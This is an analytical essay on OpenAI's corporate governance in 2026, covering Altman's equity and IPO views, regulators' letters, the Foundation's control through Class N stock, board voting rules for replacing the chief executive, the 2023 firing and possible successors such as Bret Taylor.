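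In September 2024, when OpenAI was considering changing its structure, Taylor told Fortune (2024) that the board had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would be good for the company and its mission. He said the directors had not discussed specific figures or made any decision. In 2026 Altman still had no direct equity.

In an interview that Vanity Fair published in October 2026, Altman said that turning down equity had been a mistake because most people do not think about the world that way, and called his lack of it a "big trust-destroying thing". *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) also reports his answer when asked what would happen if OpenAI went public and its share price dropped: "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." He thought that patient investors would be happy in the end, but that the mission would take priority over returns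 if the two conflicted.

This may help explain his remark that he was "zero percent" excited about running a public company. Founders often become very rich when their company lists, but Altman would have to report quarterly results and face public scrutiny for hardly any of the money. Rogelberg recounts that in the same podcast Altman acknowledged OpenAI might have to list, because it needed a lot of capital and would at some point exceed the limits on how many shareholders a private company can have. He also thought it was "cool" that ordinary investors could share in the value a company creates.

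A shareholder could therefore worry about Altman leading OpenAI through an IPO without thinking him dishonest. He had said he did not look forward to the job, and much of his wealth was in other companies. But the board could deal with much of this without replacing him. It could give him shares he would have to hold for several years, limit his new investments, and require him to sell his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI or hand them to an independent manager. These measures would do much less to resolve doubts about his honesty.

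### Congress and the state attorneys general

Politicians took up the subject within a month of the April report. In a letter on May 8, James Comer told Altman that the House Oversight Committee was investigating whether people had used nonprofits' money to inflate the value of startups. He asked for a briefing from a senior OpenAI officer who oversaw the audit committee, and for all documents since 2015 about that committee and OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest. The deadline was May 22.

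These requests were sensible, since outsiders most need to see the rules. But the letter did not legally require OpenAI to hand over the documents, as a subpoena would have. Comer also described the proposed Helion investment without mentioning that OpenAI had refused to make it.

On May 12, the day Altman testified, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" and asked the SEC to scrutinize OpenAI's filings especially closely, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*.

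The attorneys general were mainly concerned about state employees' pension funds. A company as large as OpenAI would probably join the main stock indexes soon after listing, and funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it. State pensions would therefore be "forced buyers", in the attorneys general's words, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). Investors who distrust a chief executive can normally avoid the company's shares, but these funds could not easily do so.

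The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to disclose its conflicts of interest and its executives' transactions. They also asked the SEC to find out more about Altman's firing in 2023 and the safeguards OpenAI had put in place. They argued that because Altman owned no OpenAI shares directly, his interests had "only limited alignment" with the company's financial performance, the *Journal* reported in *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*.

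Both letters relied on the *Journal*'s reporting, so they are evidence that officials took it seriously, but not independent confirmation of it. Politics may also have influenced the letters. Comer had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration, and Musk was then suing OpenAI while running a competitor. But Altman was also an ally of Trump, and a pension fund would have good reason to want these disclosures whoever asked for them.

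The SEC declined to comment on the attorneys general's request, and neither it nor the House committee appears to have announced any findings about Altman since. The trial did not settle the matter either, because the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

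## Who can replace OpenAI's chief executive

The OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors of OpenAI Group, who can dismiss Altman. OpenAI's shareholders cannot dismiss him, so those who reportedly suggested Taylor as his replacement in April 2026 would have had to persuade Altman's fellow directors.

### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of stock called Class N. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who belong to a coalition of nonprofits critical of the restructuring, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. According to Donovan, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the certificate of incorporation that Delaware approved on October 28, 2025 authorises 17,870,000,001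 common shares. The final one is probably Class N, which Aguilar and Bracy describe as a single share.

OpenAI agreed to the main terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which it signed so that the state would not object to the restructuring. While the Foundation holds Class N stock, its board can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to create other shares that carry a vote on directors, except for some acquisitions. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up Class N stock.

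OpenAI originally proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). By February 2025, the company was considering special voting rights that would let the nonprofit overrule large investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI weighs new rules to stop hostile takeovers* (2025).

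Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a campaign group's reading of the company's filings. But shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the directors in any 12 months.

| Holder | Stake in October 2025 | Estimated stake after the March 2026 funding round |
|---|---|---|
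| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | about 22% |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% | about 23% |
| Other investors, and current and former employees | 47% | about 40% |
| Buyers in the March 2026 round | none from this round | about 14% |

The estimates assume that OpenAI issued new shares for the whole $122 billion and for nothing else. If every share carries one vote, shareholders could not reach two-thirds of the vote without either the Foundation or Microsoft. To overrule the Foundation, they would therefore need Microsoft and most of the other investors.

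Even a successful shareholder rebellion would have achieved little. In April 2026 OpenAI Group had seven voting directors, so shareholders could have removed only two within a year, and the Foundation would have picked the replacements. If shareholders had removed Altman from the board, he could still have been chief executive, because the positions are separate.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

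In April 2026 Kolter was the only Foundation director without a vote on OpenAI Group's board. Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July. In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's alignment team, joined only the Foundation's board, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026). If nobody else left or moved, the Foundation then had 11 directors and OpenAI Group had nine, all of whom were also Foundation directors.

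The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI promised Delaware a second Foundation director who would stay off the company's board. Christiano's appointment would satisfy that promise. California's agreement refers to a "current" Foundation director, which may mean that someone who was already a Foundation director in October 2025 had to leave OpenAI Group's board.

On the Foundation's board, the directors must serve its mission. On OpenAI Group's board, they must also weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety and security, where they may consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors can keep these duties separate. It argues that if they are mainly loyal to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them is "effectively meaningless".

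Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in 2026 weakens this claim. He said that his Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and that nobody had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But delaying a product for a safety check is a much smaller step than removing the chief executive.

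### How many votes a dismissal would take

New bylaws from October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a newsletter item about documents from Musk's lawsuit. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss him. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert witness for Musk, analysed the change.

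The new two-thirds rule added little to Altman's protection in April 2026. OpenAI Group then had six nonemployee directors, and a simple majority of six is four, the same as two-thirds. The higher threshold began to matter when Vélez and Vince joined.

| Board of OpenAI Group | Nonemployee directors | Votes needed to dismiss | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| After the July 2026 appointments | 8 | 6 | 3 |
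| If one of those eight then moved to the Foundation's board only | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Altman would therefore need three allies in each case. Shopifreaks gives the number as two besides himself, which is right only if he can vote on his own dismissal, and the rule the newsletter describes would bar him from doing so as an employee. The newsletter's account is second-hand, and the number could change if the bylaws treat absent directors in an unusual way.

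The rule would not have prevented Altman's firing in 2023, because all three outside directors on the board at the time supported it. Directors who agree can still act quickly, but the board is now larger, so removing him would be harder if they were divided.

### How a replacement would work

OpenAI has not published a procedure for changing its chief executive. The likely sequence combines documented powers with some inference.

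1. A director raises the matter. This step is inferred. The chair would normally do it, but Taylor would be in an awkward position as the suggested successor, so another independent director would be a better choice. California's agreement requires OpenAI Group to have committees for pay and for nominations and governance, made up entirely of independent directors. Either would be a natural place to start.

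2. Directors with a personal interest step aside. California's agreement requires conflict-of-interest policies, but how they would apply here is inferred. Altman would have no vote under the reported bylaw. Taylor should withdraw if he wants the job, since he would otherwise be helping to create a vacancy that he might fill. Without him, four of the other five nonemployee directors would have had to support a dismissal in April 2026.

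3. The remaining directors vote. The two-thirds threshold comes from the second-hand account of the bylaws. That choosing a chief executive is the board's job is better established. Schizer told the court that it was a particularly important responsibility, and that a board could properly dismiss a chief executive who was not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported.

4. The board names an interim chief executive. This is inferred from 2023, when the directors appointed two within days. If Taylor filled in, he would no longer count as independent, because California's agreement excludes employees and managers from that category.

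5. The board appoints a permanent successor. This is also inferred. A simple majority may be enough, because the reported two-thirds rule covers dismissals.

6. The Foundation intervenes if the company's board cannot agree. Its power to replace directors is documented, but its use in this situation is hypothetical. Suppose that in April three of the six nonemployee directors had wanted Altman to go and three had wanted him to stay. The vote would have failed at OpenAI Group. On the Foundation's board, however, Kolter could have joined the critics and given them a majority of four to three, provided that Altman did not vote. They could then have replaced the directors who had blocked the dismissal. If Altman had voted, the result would have been a tie. This assumes that the Foundation decides such matters by simple majority.

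7. OpenAI informs regulators and business partners. California's agreement requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in control of the company, its mission or the Foundation's right to appoint directors, or before either organisation moves its headquarters out of the state. A new chief executive is not on that list, so the state would not have to approve one. How partners would respond is inferred.

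The attorneys general could still act if the Foundation's directors failed in their duties, for example by keeping company directors who undermined the mission. California's attorney general has an open investigation into OpenAI, as his office confirmed to Aguilar and Bracy. But neither state has kept a power to choose the chief executive, so an attorney general who objected to Altman would have to challenge the directors.

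Microsoft's main published terms with OpenAI concern technology and computing. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until experts verify that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. A new chief executive would inherit these commitments. Some lenders and partners ask for the right to reconsider a deal if a particular executive leaves, so the directors would want to check for such clauses before voting.

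### What doubting shareholders could do

A shareholder with doubts about Altman could start by talking to a director in private. The directors could legitimately consider a claim that the IPO would go better under someone else, because OpenAI Group's board has to weigh shareholders' financial interests on most matters. A large investor would probably get a hearing, but a former employee with a few shares might not.

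Refusing to invest more would put greater pressure on the board, at least when OpenAI needed money. In mid-April 2026 it had just closed a $122 billion round, so this threat was unusually weak. The threat would become stronger as the IPO approached, because the banks selling the shares would want to know whether big investors planned to buy. Investors who doubted Altman might then be able to say what they would pay for shares if OpenAI had a different chief executive.

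Shares in a private company are harder to sell than shares in a listed one, because the seller has to find a buyer and often needs the company's permission. Shareholders who sell also have little influence afterward. Many sales at low prices would embarrass the board, but a sale by one small investor would probably go unnoticed.

Shareholders can also talk to reporters, which may be how the April report came about. Doing so shows other investors that they are not alone in their doubts. But directors may then feel obliged to defend their chief executive in public, which would make it harder for them to change their position later.

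Lawsuits are a poor way to replace an executive, since American courts usually leave such decisions to directors. Delaware law also lets shareholders sue over how a public benefit corporation balances profit and its other duties only if they own at least 2% of it. At OpenAI's March valuation, that would take about $17 billion of shares. The threshold does not apply to a suit claiming that a conflict of interest had cost the company money, but OpenAI had turned down the Helion investment that worried people most. (Musk asked a court to remove Altman, in a case based on OpenAI's history as a charity.)

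### Why the 2023 firing failed

The board that fired Altman in November 2023 had the legal power to do so, and OpenAI's investors could not overrule it. Fortune (2023) reported that the investors had no board seats and no warning, and that their shares of future profits gave them no influence over the decision. But Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

The directors had not made sure anyone was ready to run the company without Altman. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, so the board had time to prepare a successor. It chose Murati, who began trying to bring Altman back, and then replaced her with Shear, an outsider few employees had reason to follow.

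More than 90% of the staff signed the letter threatening to quit. Murati, whom the board had just promoted, was one of them (Foley & Lardner, 2024). A company can replace a few unhappy managers, but an AI developer that loses nine-tenths of its staff has lost most of what its investors paid for.

In June 2026 Murati said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly (凤凰网, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026, relaying a Bloomberg report). She was defending her own decision, but the number of signatures supports her claim. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, gave a less flattering account, testifying that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the wind. If Toner was right, the board might have changed the outcome by winning over Murati, its interim chief executive, before announcing the firing.

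Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat believable because they could leave together for a rich company that already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. They also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging a sale that would let staff cash in shares they could not otherwise trade, and the sale was back on track once Altman returned, according to Foley & Lardner.

Some of this could happen again, because employees still have leverage. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe a dispute that Greg Brockman lost to staff. But OpenAI now employs thousands of people, and it would be much harder to get 90% of them to sign a letter over a weekend. Many have joined since 2023 and may feel less loyal to Altman.

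The employees' financial interests are also less clear than in 2023, when the quickest way to rescue the share sale was to bring Altman back. Before an IPO, staff might fear that a sudden firing would delay the listing, but they might welcome an orderly change if they thought investors would pay more for shares under a new chief executive. After a listing, employees could sell shares on the stock exchange once any initial restrictions had expired, so they would depend less on a particular deal going through.

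Microsoft would have more to lose from hiring all of OpenAI's staff. It owns a large stake in OpenAI Group, which would be worth much less without them, and OpenAI is one of its biggest cloud customers. Microsoft could still offer Altman a job, or threaten to, but other companies would compete for the employees. Some would likely go to Anthropic or Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab. Departures to several companies could damage OpenAI just as much without forcing its board to reinstate anyone.

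Investors could still pressure the directors, though they might not all want the same thing. In 2023 the people with the most at stake pushed for Altman's return, but by April 2026 shareholders were reportedly divided about him. Two weeks after the April report, Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of another dramatic firing, though she thought the new directors were pressing the company harder for returns. A negotiated departure, with a successor in place and Altman's public support, would avoid most of the problems that defeated the old board.

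### What a listing would change

A listing would give outsiders more information about Altman's conflicts of interest. SEC rules require companies to disclose deals worth more than $120,000 in which an executive, director or large shareholder has a material interest. The S-1 for an IPO in 2027 would normally cover such deals back to 2024, the year of OpenAI's first agreement with Helion. It would not have to include a deal that OpenAI had rejected, so investors might never learn from it about the proposed $500 million investment. Aguilar and Bracy say the SEC has proposed lighter disclosure rules for companies with high valuations, and they want it to hold OpenAI to a stricter standard.

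The directors would also have to publicly disclose a dismissal of the chief executive within four business days. In practice they would need an explanation ready at once, because the share price would react to the news.

Stock exchange rules would add fewer requirements for OpenAI than for most companies. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq normally require a majority of independent directors and independent oversight of pay and nominations. They exempt companies in which one holder controls more than half the votes for directors, and OpenAI would probably qualify because of the Foundation's Class N stock. But California's agreement already requires an independent majority and independent committees, so OpenAI could not use the exemption to avoid them. The exchanges would also require an independent audit committee.

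Under California's agreement, OpenAI Group's board decides for itself whether a director's outside interests compromise their independence. The exchanges would add some fixed tests. For example, Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince run companies that buy from OpenAI. Under the New York exchange's rules, these purchases would disqualify them only if the payments exceeded a threshold, generally 2% of the customer's revenue.

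If OpenAI went public, shareholders would get advisory votes on executive pay and could much more easily sue over the balance between profit and mission. Delaware requires shareholders to own 2% of a company's shares to bring such a lawsuit, but for a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less. Neither change would let shareholders choose the chief executive or elect the directors who do.

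The Foundation would keep its control after the listing unless its own board agreed to give it up. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that these powers will continue. Anthropic has already sold shares to the public without giving them control of the board. When it listed in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust had the right to appoint most of the directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* Similarly, if OpenAI's public shareholders lost confidence in Altman, they could easily sell their shares, but they would have to persuade the Foundation's directors to replace him.

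## Bret Taylor as a possible chief executive

Taylor's experience made him a credible candidate. He had helped to run a listed software company with about as much revenue as OpenAI, although he had never led a company through an IPO. But he was difficult to appoint because in April 2026 he was already chief executive of another AI company, Sierra.

### Taylor's career

Taylor joined Google as a product manager in 2003 and helped create Google Maps, which launched in 2005. In 2007 he co-founded FriendFeed, a site that gathered people's posts from different social networks, and became its chief executive. Facebook bought FriendFeed in 2009 for about $50 million and made Taylor its chief technology officer in 2010. Fortune (2025) credits him with leading the team that invented Facebook's "like" button.

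These jobs are good evidence that Taylor can build products that very large numbers of people use. They would also help him win over OpenAI's engineers, whose support any new chief executive would need after what happened in 2023. But they provide little evidence of whether he can manage a big organisation, since FriendFeed had only about a dozen employees.

Taylor's only close experience of an IPO was at Facebook. The company went public in May 2012, raising $16 billion at a valuation of about $104 billion, and its shares then lost more than half their value in under four months. Taylor was still chief technology officer when it listed, but announced within a month that he was leaving. The job of answering to investors fell mainly to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and David Ebersman, the finance chief.

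Taylor next co-founded Quip, which made software for writing and editing documents together online. Salesforce bought it in 2016 for about $750 million. He became Salesforce's chief operating officer in 2019 and co-chief executive, alongside Marc Benioff, in November 2021.

Taylor's time at Salesforce is the best argument for giving him the OpenAI job. When he became co-chief executive, Salesforce had more than 70,000 employees and annual revenue of about $26 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's in March 2026. It sold software to large businesses, the customers OpenAI was trying to win from Anthropic. It had been public since 2004, so Taylor had to report quarterly results and answer analysts' questions, which Altman has never done as a chief executive.

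But he held the job for only 14 months and shared it with Salesforce's founder, who also chaired the board, so it is hard to know how many of the big decisions were Taylor's. Salesforce had steady subscription income and did not need to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing. Altman has been unusually good at raising money on that scale, and nothing in Taylor's career shows whether he could do the same.

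Taylor became chair of Twitter's board in November 2021, less than five months before Elon Musk offered to buy the company. The board first adopted a "poison pill", a measure that makes a hostile takeover more expensive, and then agreed to sell for $44 billion. When Musk tried to back out in July 2022, Twitter sued to hold him to the contract. He completed the purchase at the original price in October, although technology shares had fallen sharply in the meantime.

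Robison (2024), in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*, describes Taylor as "running point" on the negotiations with Musk. Twitter's shareholders did very well out of them. This suggests that Taylor stays calm under pressure and will go to court if necessary, both useful qualities in the head of a company that Musk has also tried to buy. (In February 2025 OpenAI's board, with Taylor as chair, rejected a $97.4 billion offer from a group led by Musk.)

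The Twitter sale is weaker evidence of how Taylor would run OpenAI. He was a part-time chair and left daily management to Parag Agrawal, the chief executive. Twitter's directors could concentrate on getting a good price, while OpenAI's also have to consider its mission. Selling a company to one determined buyer is also different from persuading thousands of investors to buy and hold its shares.

### Sierra

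Taylor founded Sierra with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive, and launched it publicly in February 2024. It builds AI agents that answer customers' calls and messages for large companies. It charges for results, such as a resolved complaint or a paid insurance claim, rather than for each user or the amount of text the AI handles.

In *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), a post dated November 23, Sierra announced that it was raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. That was almost double its May valuation of $15.8 billion, according to *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, passed $400 million in October. Investors were paying about 75 times revenue, compared with about 35 times for OpenAI in March. A price that high depends on rapid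 growth and probably on Taylor staying.

When the April report appeared, Sierra's previous funding round had valued it at about $10 billion. On May 4, 18 days later, the company announced that it had raised another $950 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra valued at $15B in new $950M funding round* (2026). Rounds of this size usually take weeks to arrange, so Taylor was probably negotiating with investors while some of OpenAI's shareholders were suggesting him as Altman's replacement. People who put that much money into a startup normally expect its founder to stay for a while.

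Taylor does not appear to have said publicly whether he wants to run OpenAI or would refuse. The closest evidence is what he said about being its chair. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 he confirmed his time in the role would be temporary. He gave no end date beyond saying that it would be when OpenAI was in a "stable state". He also said that he spent most of his time on Sierra. He was still doing both jobs in November 2026.

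Taylor's explanation for becoming chair, however, suggests that he might step in as chief executive in a crisis, at least for a few months. He told Robison that he had been anxious during the weekend of Altman's firing that OpenAI's mission was at risk, and that he had agreed to become chair because he cared so much about it. He was deep in preparations to launch Sierra at the time, so he has taken on a demanding second role in a crisis before.

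#### Sierra's dealings with OpenAI

Sierra buys AI models from OpenAI and several other developers. When Taylor launched the company, he told Robison that he saw no inherent conflict between his two roles. He said that his work at OpenAI was governance rather than daily operations, and that Sierra was making a product for businesses rather than trying to build artificial general intelligence. He promised to recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap".

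LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had been more cautious. Robison points out that Hoffman gave up his seat on OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest with other AI startups he was involved in.

The overlap was small in early 2024, when OpenAI mostly supplied the models and Sierra used them to build customer-service products. It grew much larger in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, which helps businesses deploy AI agents to answer questions, resolve problems and take approved actions. On its help pages, OpenAI calls customer support and voice "strong early use cases" for Presence. Those uses are Sierra's main business, so Taylor now chairs the board of a company that supplies Sierra and competes with it.

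Neither company appears to have said whether Taylor stepped out of any discussions about Presence. He may not have needed to, because boards do not usually vote on individual products. But directors discuss strategy, and OpenAI's plans for business customers would be valuable to a competitor. Taylor's promise leaves it unclear who decides when there is an overlap.

Sierra's investors are another complication. GV, the venture capital arm of Alphabet, was one of two firms that led its May round. Alphabet also owns Google and competes with OpenAI. GV and all of Sierra's other previous lead investors were investing again in November. In the announcement of that round, Taylor and Bavor cited the recent IPO of "a five year old AI lab", meaning Anthropic, as evidence of how fast AI was moving. Although natural for the founders of an AI startup, the example was slightly odd coming from the chair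 of OpenAI's board, because Anthropic is a competitor.

#### Why recusal would not be enough

As chief executive, Taylor could not avoid conflicts of interest as easily as a part-time chair, who can leave the room when the board discusses customer service. He would influence what Sierra paid for OpenAI's models, how early it could use new ones, and how much OpenAI spent on Presence. If he stayed out of every decision that might affect Sierra, someone else would have to run much of OpenAI's business with corporate customers.

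Taylor's stake in Sierra weakens the case for him among shareholders who disliked Altman's outside investments. At a valuation of $30 billion, every 1% of Sierra is worth $300 million. Unless Taylor gave up his shares, OpenAI would be replacing a chief executive who owned part of a possible electricity supplier with one who owned part of a customer and competitor.

OpenAI could deal with the problem in several ways, each with drawbacks. Taylor could hand Sierra over to Bavor and sell his shares, although selling a large stake in a private company takes time and his departure might lower the price. An independent manager could instead hold the shares for him. This would keep him out of Sierra's decisions, but he would still know he owned part of the company.

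OpenAI could also buy Sierra. At its November valuation, Sierra would cost about 3.5% of what OpenAI was worth in March, and OpenAI could pay in shares. But this would be a related-party transaction far larger than the Helion investment OpenAI turned down. Directors with no financial interest in Sierra would have to negotiate the price, and they would be under pressure to agree if they had already decided they wanted Taylor. There is no sign that either company has considered such a deal.

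### A chair who is also a candidate

A board chair normally leads the other directors in judging the chief executive's performance, and that judgement is harder to trust if the chair could inherit the job. The chair might exaggerate the chief executive's mistakes out of ambition, or defend a poor chief executive for too long to avoid looking ambitious. The chief executive also has a reason to be less open with a possible rival, which would be a particular problem at OpenAI, where the old board fired Altman for not being candid.

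The other directors are also in an awkward position, because they have worked with Taylor for years and may find it hard to say that an outsider would do the job better. One of OpenAI's newer directors, Robin Vince of BNY, has a business connection to Taylor, whose company Sierra lists the bank as a customer. The connection may be minor, but Vince would need to disclose it before voting on Taylor's appointment.

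A director who wants to become chief executive usually leaves the search committee and stays out of discussions about the current chief executive and the other candidates. Another independent director takes charge, often with help from a recruitment firm, so that the board can compare its colleague with outside candidates. If the chair gets the job, many boards then appoint a new chair.

It is less obvious what to do when other people suggest the chair for the job. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Taylor had not applied for it in April 2026. If a chair had to withdraw whenever an unnamed source mentioned him to a newspaper, anyone could remove him from the discussion by calling a reporter. It would be better for the directors to ask him privately whether he would consider the job. If he said no, he could continue as before, but if he said yes or hesitated, another director could take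 over.

Taylor's withdrawal from a vote on Altman would make Altman harder to dismiss. Under the two-thirds rule, Altman normally needs three allies to survive. If Taylor withdrew but still counted toward the total, two allies would have been enough in April, and the same is true of the larger board in place since July. Shareholders who wanted a new chief executive may therefore have hurt their own cause by suggesting Taylor, the chair.

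#### How directors have done as chief executives

In "Succeeding at Succession", published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2010, James Citrin and Dayton Ogden of the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart studied 300 changes of chief executive at S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2008. Overall, executives promoted from within and those hired from outside performed about equally well, but insiders tended to do better at healthy companies and outsiders at troubled ones.

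Directors who became chief executive did better than either group, probably because they already knew the company but had not spent years defending its strategy. Taylor fits this description quite well, since by April 2026 he had chaired OpenAI's board for more than two years without managing any part of the business.

The finding is encouraging for his supporters but not strong evidence. Only a small minority of new chief executives come from the board this way, so a few very good or bad results could change the average. Boards also don't pick these directors at random, and may appoint one only when they have an exceptional colleague. The companies in the study were already public, and probably few of the directors were running a fast-growing startup that competed with their new employer.

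Boeing is a more worrying precedent. David Calhoun became its chair in October 2019, while the company was dealing with two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft. In November he publicly defended the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, saying Muilenburg had done everything right. Seven weeks later the board removed Muilenburg and named Calhoun to replace him, and another director took over as chair. Calhoun left the job in 2024, after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight and renewed concerns about Boeing's manufacturing.

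General Motors is closer to OpenAI in one respect, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its chair, Ed Whitacre, became chief executive in December 2009 after the board pushed out Fritz Henderson. Whitacre did not want to stay long, so another director, Dan Akerson, replaced him in September 2010. The company went public 11 weeks later. A board can therefore appoint one of its own members as chief executive shortly before an IPO and still complete the offering. But GM had recently been through bankruptcy and the US government owned most of it, so investors already expected upheaval.

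### The other possible successors

Taylor was the only person the *Journal* named, but OpenAI had other executives with relevant experience.

| Possible successor | Experience as a chief executive | Experience of going public | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Co-chief executive of Salesforce for 14 months; runs Sierra | Chief technology officer at Facebook's IPO in 2012 | Sierra, and his position as chair |
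| Fidji Simo | Ran Instacart from 2021 to 2025 | Led Instacart's IPO in 2023 | On medical leave from April 2026; left her post in July |
| Greg Brockman | None at a large company | None | Close ties to Altman, including shared investments |
| Sarah Friar | Ran Nextdoor, a much smaller company | Finance chief at Square's IPO in 2015; took Nextdoor public in 2021 | Strained relationship with Altman |

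On paper, Simo was a better candidate than Taylor. She had run Instacart, a grocery delivery company, before and after its IPO. She had also dealt with a fall in valuation, which OpenAI's investors might face too. Instacart listed at about $10 billion, far below the $39 billion at which private investors had valued it in 2021. At OpenAI she already ran the product and business teams, so she could have taken over without much disruption.

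Simo's illness made this impossible. She was on leave when the April report appeared, and it was unclear when she could return. In July she stepped down to focus on her recovery, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery* (2026). Her absence may help explain why shareholders thought of Taylor, although the *Journal* did not make that connection.

Brockman gained the most from Fidji Simo's departure. He took over the ChatGPT product business (PYMNTS, *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure*, 2026), and by November the new head of corporate affairs also reported to him (Constantin, *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*, 2026). He co-founded OpenAI, knows its technology far better than Taylor does, and could start at once. If Altman left suddenly, Brockman would be the obvious person to keep the company running.

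He would be a less natural choice for investors who wanted a change. Brockman followed Altman out in 2023 and shares some of his investments, so some of the questions about conflicts of interest would follow him into the job. He has also never run a listed company. (Before OpenAI he was chief technology officer of Stripe, which is still private.)

Friar knew more about going public than anyone else in the table. She was finance chief of the payments company Square when it listed, and later took the neighbourhood social network Nextdoor public by merging it with a listed company. But her job was not secure, as Peers had noted in April. Her reported caution about listing OpenAI might have reassured some investors, but not those who wanted to sell soon.

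The board could also have looked outside the company. An outsider would have no ties to Altman or Sierra, but would need time to learn how OpenAI works and to win over its researchers. Emmett Shear's appointment in 2023 quickly failed, which suggests how hard this can be, though Shear had to start in the middle of a staff revolt.

### What Altman has said about succession

OpenAI has not publicly named a successor to Altman. In late 2025, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen on a podcast that he should be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company run by an AI chief executive. He was making a point about how capable AI will become, but the board needs a person to sign an S-1 and answer investors' questions.

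The list of capable colleagues in his November 2023 message to staff was more practical. The first two names were Mira Murati, who left in 2024 to start her own AI company, and Brad Lightcap, who was no longer chief operating officer by the time of the April report. Several others on the list have also left, including co-founder John Schulman and Jan Leike, who led work on AI safety.

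## What Taylor's public support for Altman shows

Taylor publicly backed Altman at least five times between November 2023 and May 2026, so he probably meant what he told the *Journal* in April. But a board's chair usually praises the chief executive even when the directors are considering replacing them, so Taylor's statement is weak evidence of what OpenAI's board intended.

### The WilmerHale review

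Taylor's first message to staff as chair, at the end of November 2023, was friendly but noncommittal. OpenAI published it alongside Altman's. Taylor wrote that the board was "thrilled that Sam, Mira and Greg are back together leading the company", welcoming Altman no more warmly than Murati or Brockman. He also promised a review of Altman's firing, and he could hardly clear Altman before it began.

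Taylor did not expect to be chair for long. When he shared the message online, he wrote that he already had "a full plate of commitments" and intended to "step away" once the board had stabilised the company, recruited new directors and improved its governance (Taylor, 2023). He was still chair when the April report appeared, nearly two and a half years later. He presumably meant what he wrote, but his plans changed. His opinion of Altman could change too, even if his endorsement was sincere.

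The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI published a summary of its findings:

- The old board fired Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down.
- Its announcement of November 17 accurately described the decision and the reasons for it.
- The directors were not acting on concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
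- They moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and they did not expect to destabilise the company.
- They had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

These findings fall well short of clearing Altman. A board can have good reasons to fire someone without being obliged to. In its announcement, the old board accused him of not being consistently candid. WilmerHale confirmed that this was the directors' real reason, but the summary leaves open whether they were right.

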